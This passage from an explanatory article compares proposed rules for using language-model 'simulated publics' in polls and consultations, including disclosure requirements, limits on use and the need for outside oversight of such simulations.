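Several organisations have proposed rules for simulated publics, and they agree more than the dispute over the Axios article might suggest. Rothschild and colleagues limit simulated answers to pretesting, pilot studies and exploratory checks, all clearly labelled. Partnership on AI also accepts simulated answers for refining a draft questionnaire, and suggests that developers new to public engagement could practise on simulated people before meeting real people. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas that political parties shouldn't use simulated focus groups to learn how voters make sense of politics.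 He would let parties use them to test a message if the decision is minor and reversible and the simulation resembles real voters closely enough, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

| Source | What users should disclose or check | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|
| Rothschild and colleagues | Which tasks AI performed, how many humans answered, how people validated and oversaw the work | Labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory checks |
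| Partnership on AI | Whether the tool gives people more or less power over decisions | Preparing for engagement with people |
| eWEEK | Agreement with real population data; whether communities can see, contest and correct how the model represents them | No replacement of public input that the law requires |
| Novelli, in Karpas | Purpose, risk of the decision, closeness to real voters | Minor, reversible decisions |
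| 50+1 | Whether every respondent is human | No simulated or partly simulated polls in its averages |

The strictest rule is 50+1's, which also excludes polls that combine human and simulated answers. The Pew Research Center likewise interviews only real people. 50+1's rule makes sense for a website that can't tell how much information each mixed poll contains, but it would be too strict for the benefits office, because a properly calibrated estimate remains unbiased even if the simulation is poor. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a Princeton researcher, told Key that combining the two kinds of answers is "kind of like magic", though the measured gains are mostly small.

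The disclosures that Rothschild and colleagues require would have prevented most of the confusion over the maternal health "poll". Heartland Forward would have had to state that it had no human respondents and explain how the results had been validated, instead of just calling them accurate. Rothschild and colleagues also advise researchers not to assume that good performance on one task will carry over to another, and not to rely on language models alone to evaluate the work of language models.

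Rothschild and colleagues recommend fuller documentation for studies that others need to reproduce or audit. A public body should provide it whenever a simulation influences a decision, including the exact prompts, the model version, the number of runs and the results of the other set-ups it tried, because a different set-up can reverse a conclusion. Publishing the prompts would also let claimants see how the office had described them. If a claimant's simulated profile says she "finds new technology difficult", she can object that the real difficulty is the screen reader.

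This is close to what Agnew and colleagues suggest for anyone who still wants to use substitutes, which is to involve participants in setting the agenda and then let them monitor whether the simulation represents their concerns. The office could simulate objections to the chatbot, then pay 30 claimants, including some with impaired vision, to correct the list. The simulation would save the office some preparation, and the claimants could still add a problem the model had missed or tell the office to abandon the plan.

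Nearly all these rules work only if someone outside the organization running the simulation knows about it. Rothschild and colleagues wrote theirs for people who produce surveys, not for vendors, and a label protects only those who see the published result. An AI company that privately simulates the public before a launch has no published result to label. For decisions that people can't avoid, a regulator could instead ask the company how many affected people it consulted (zero, if it relied entirely on a simulation), what they objected to and what it changed as a result.
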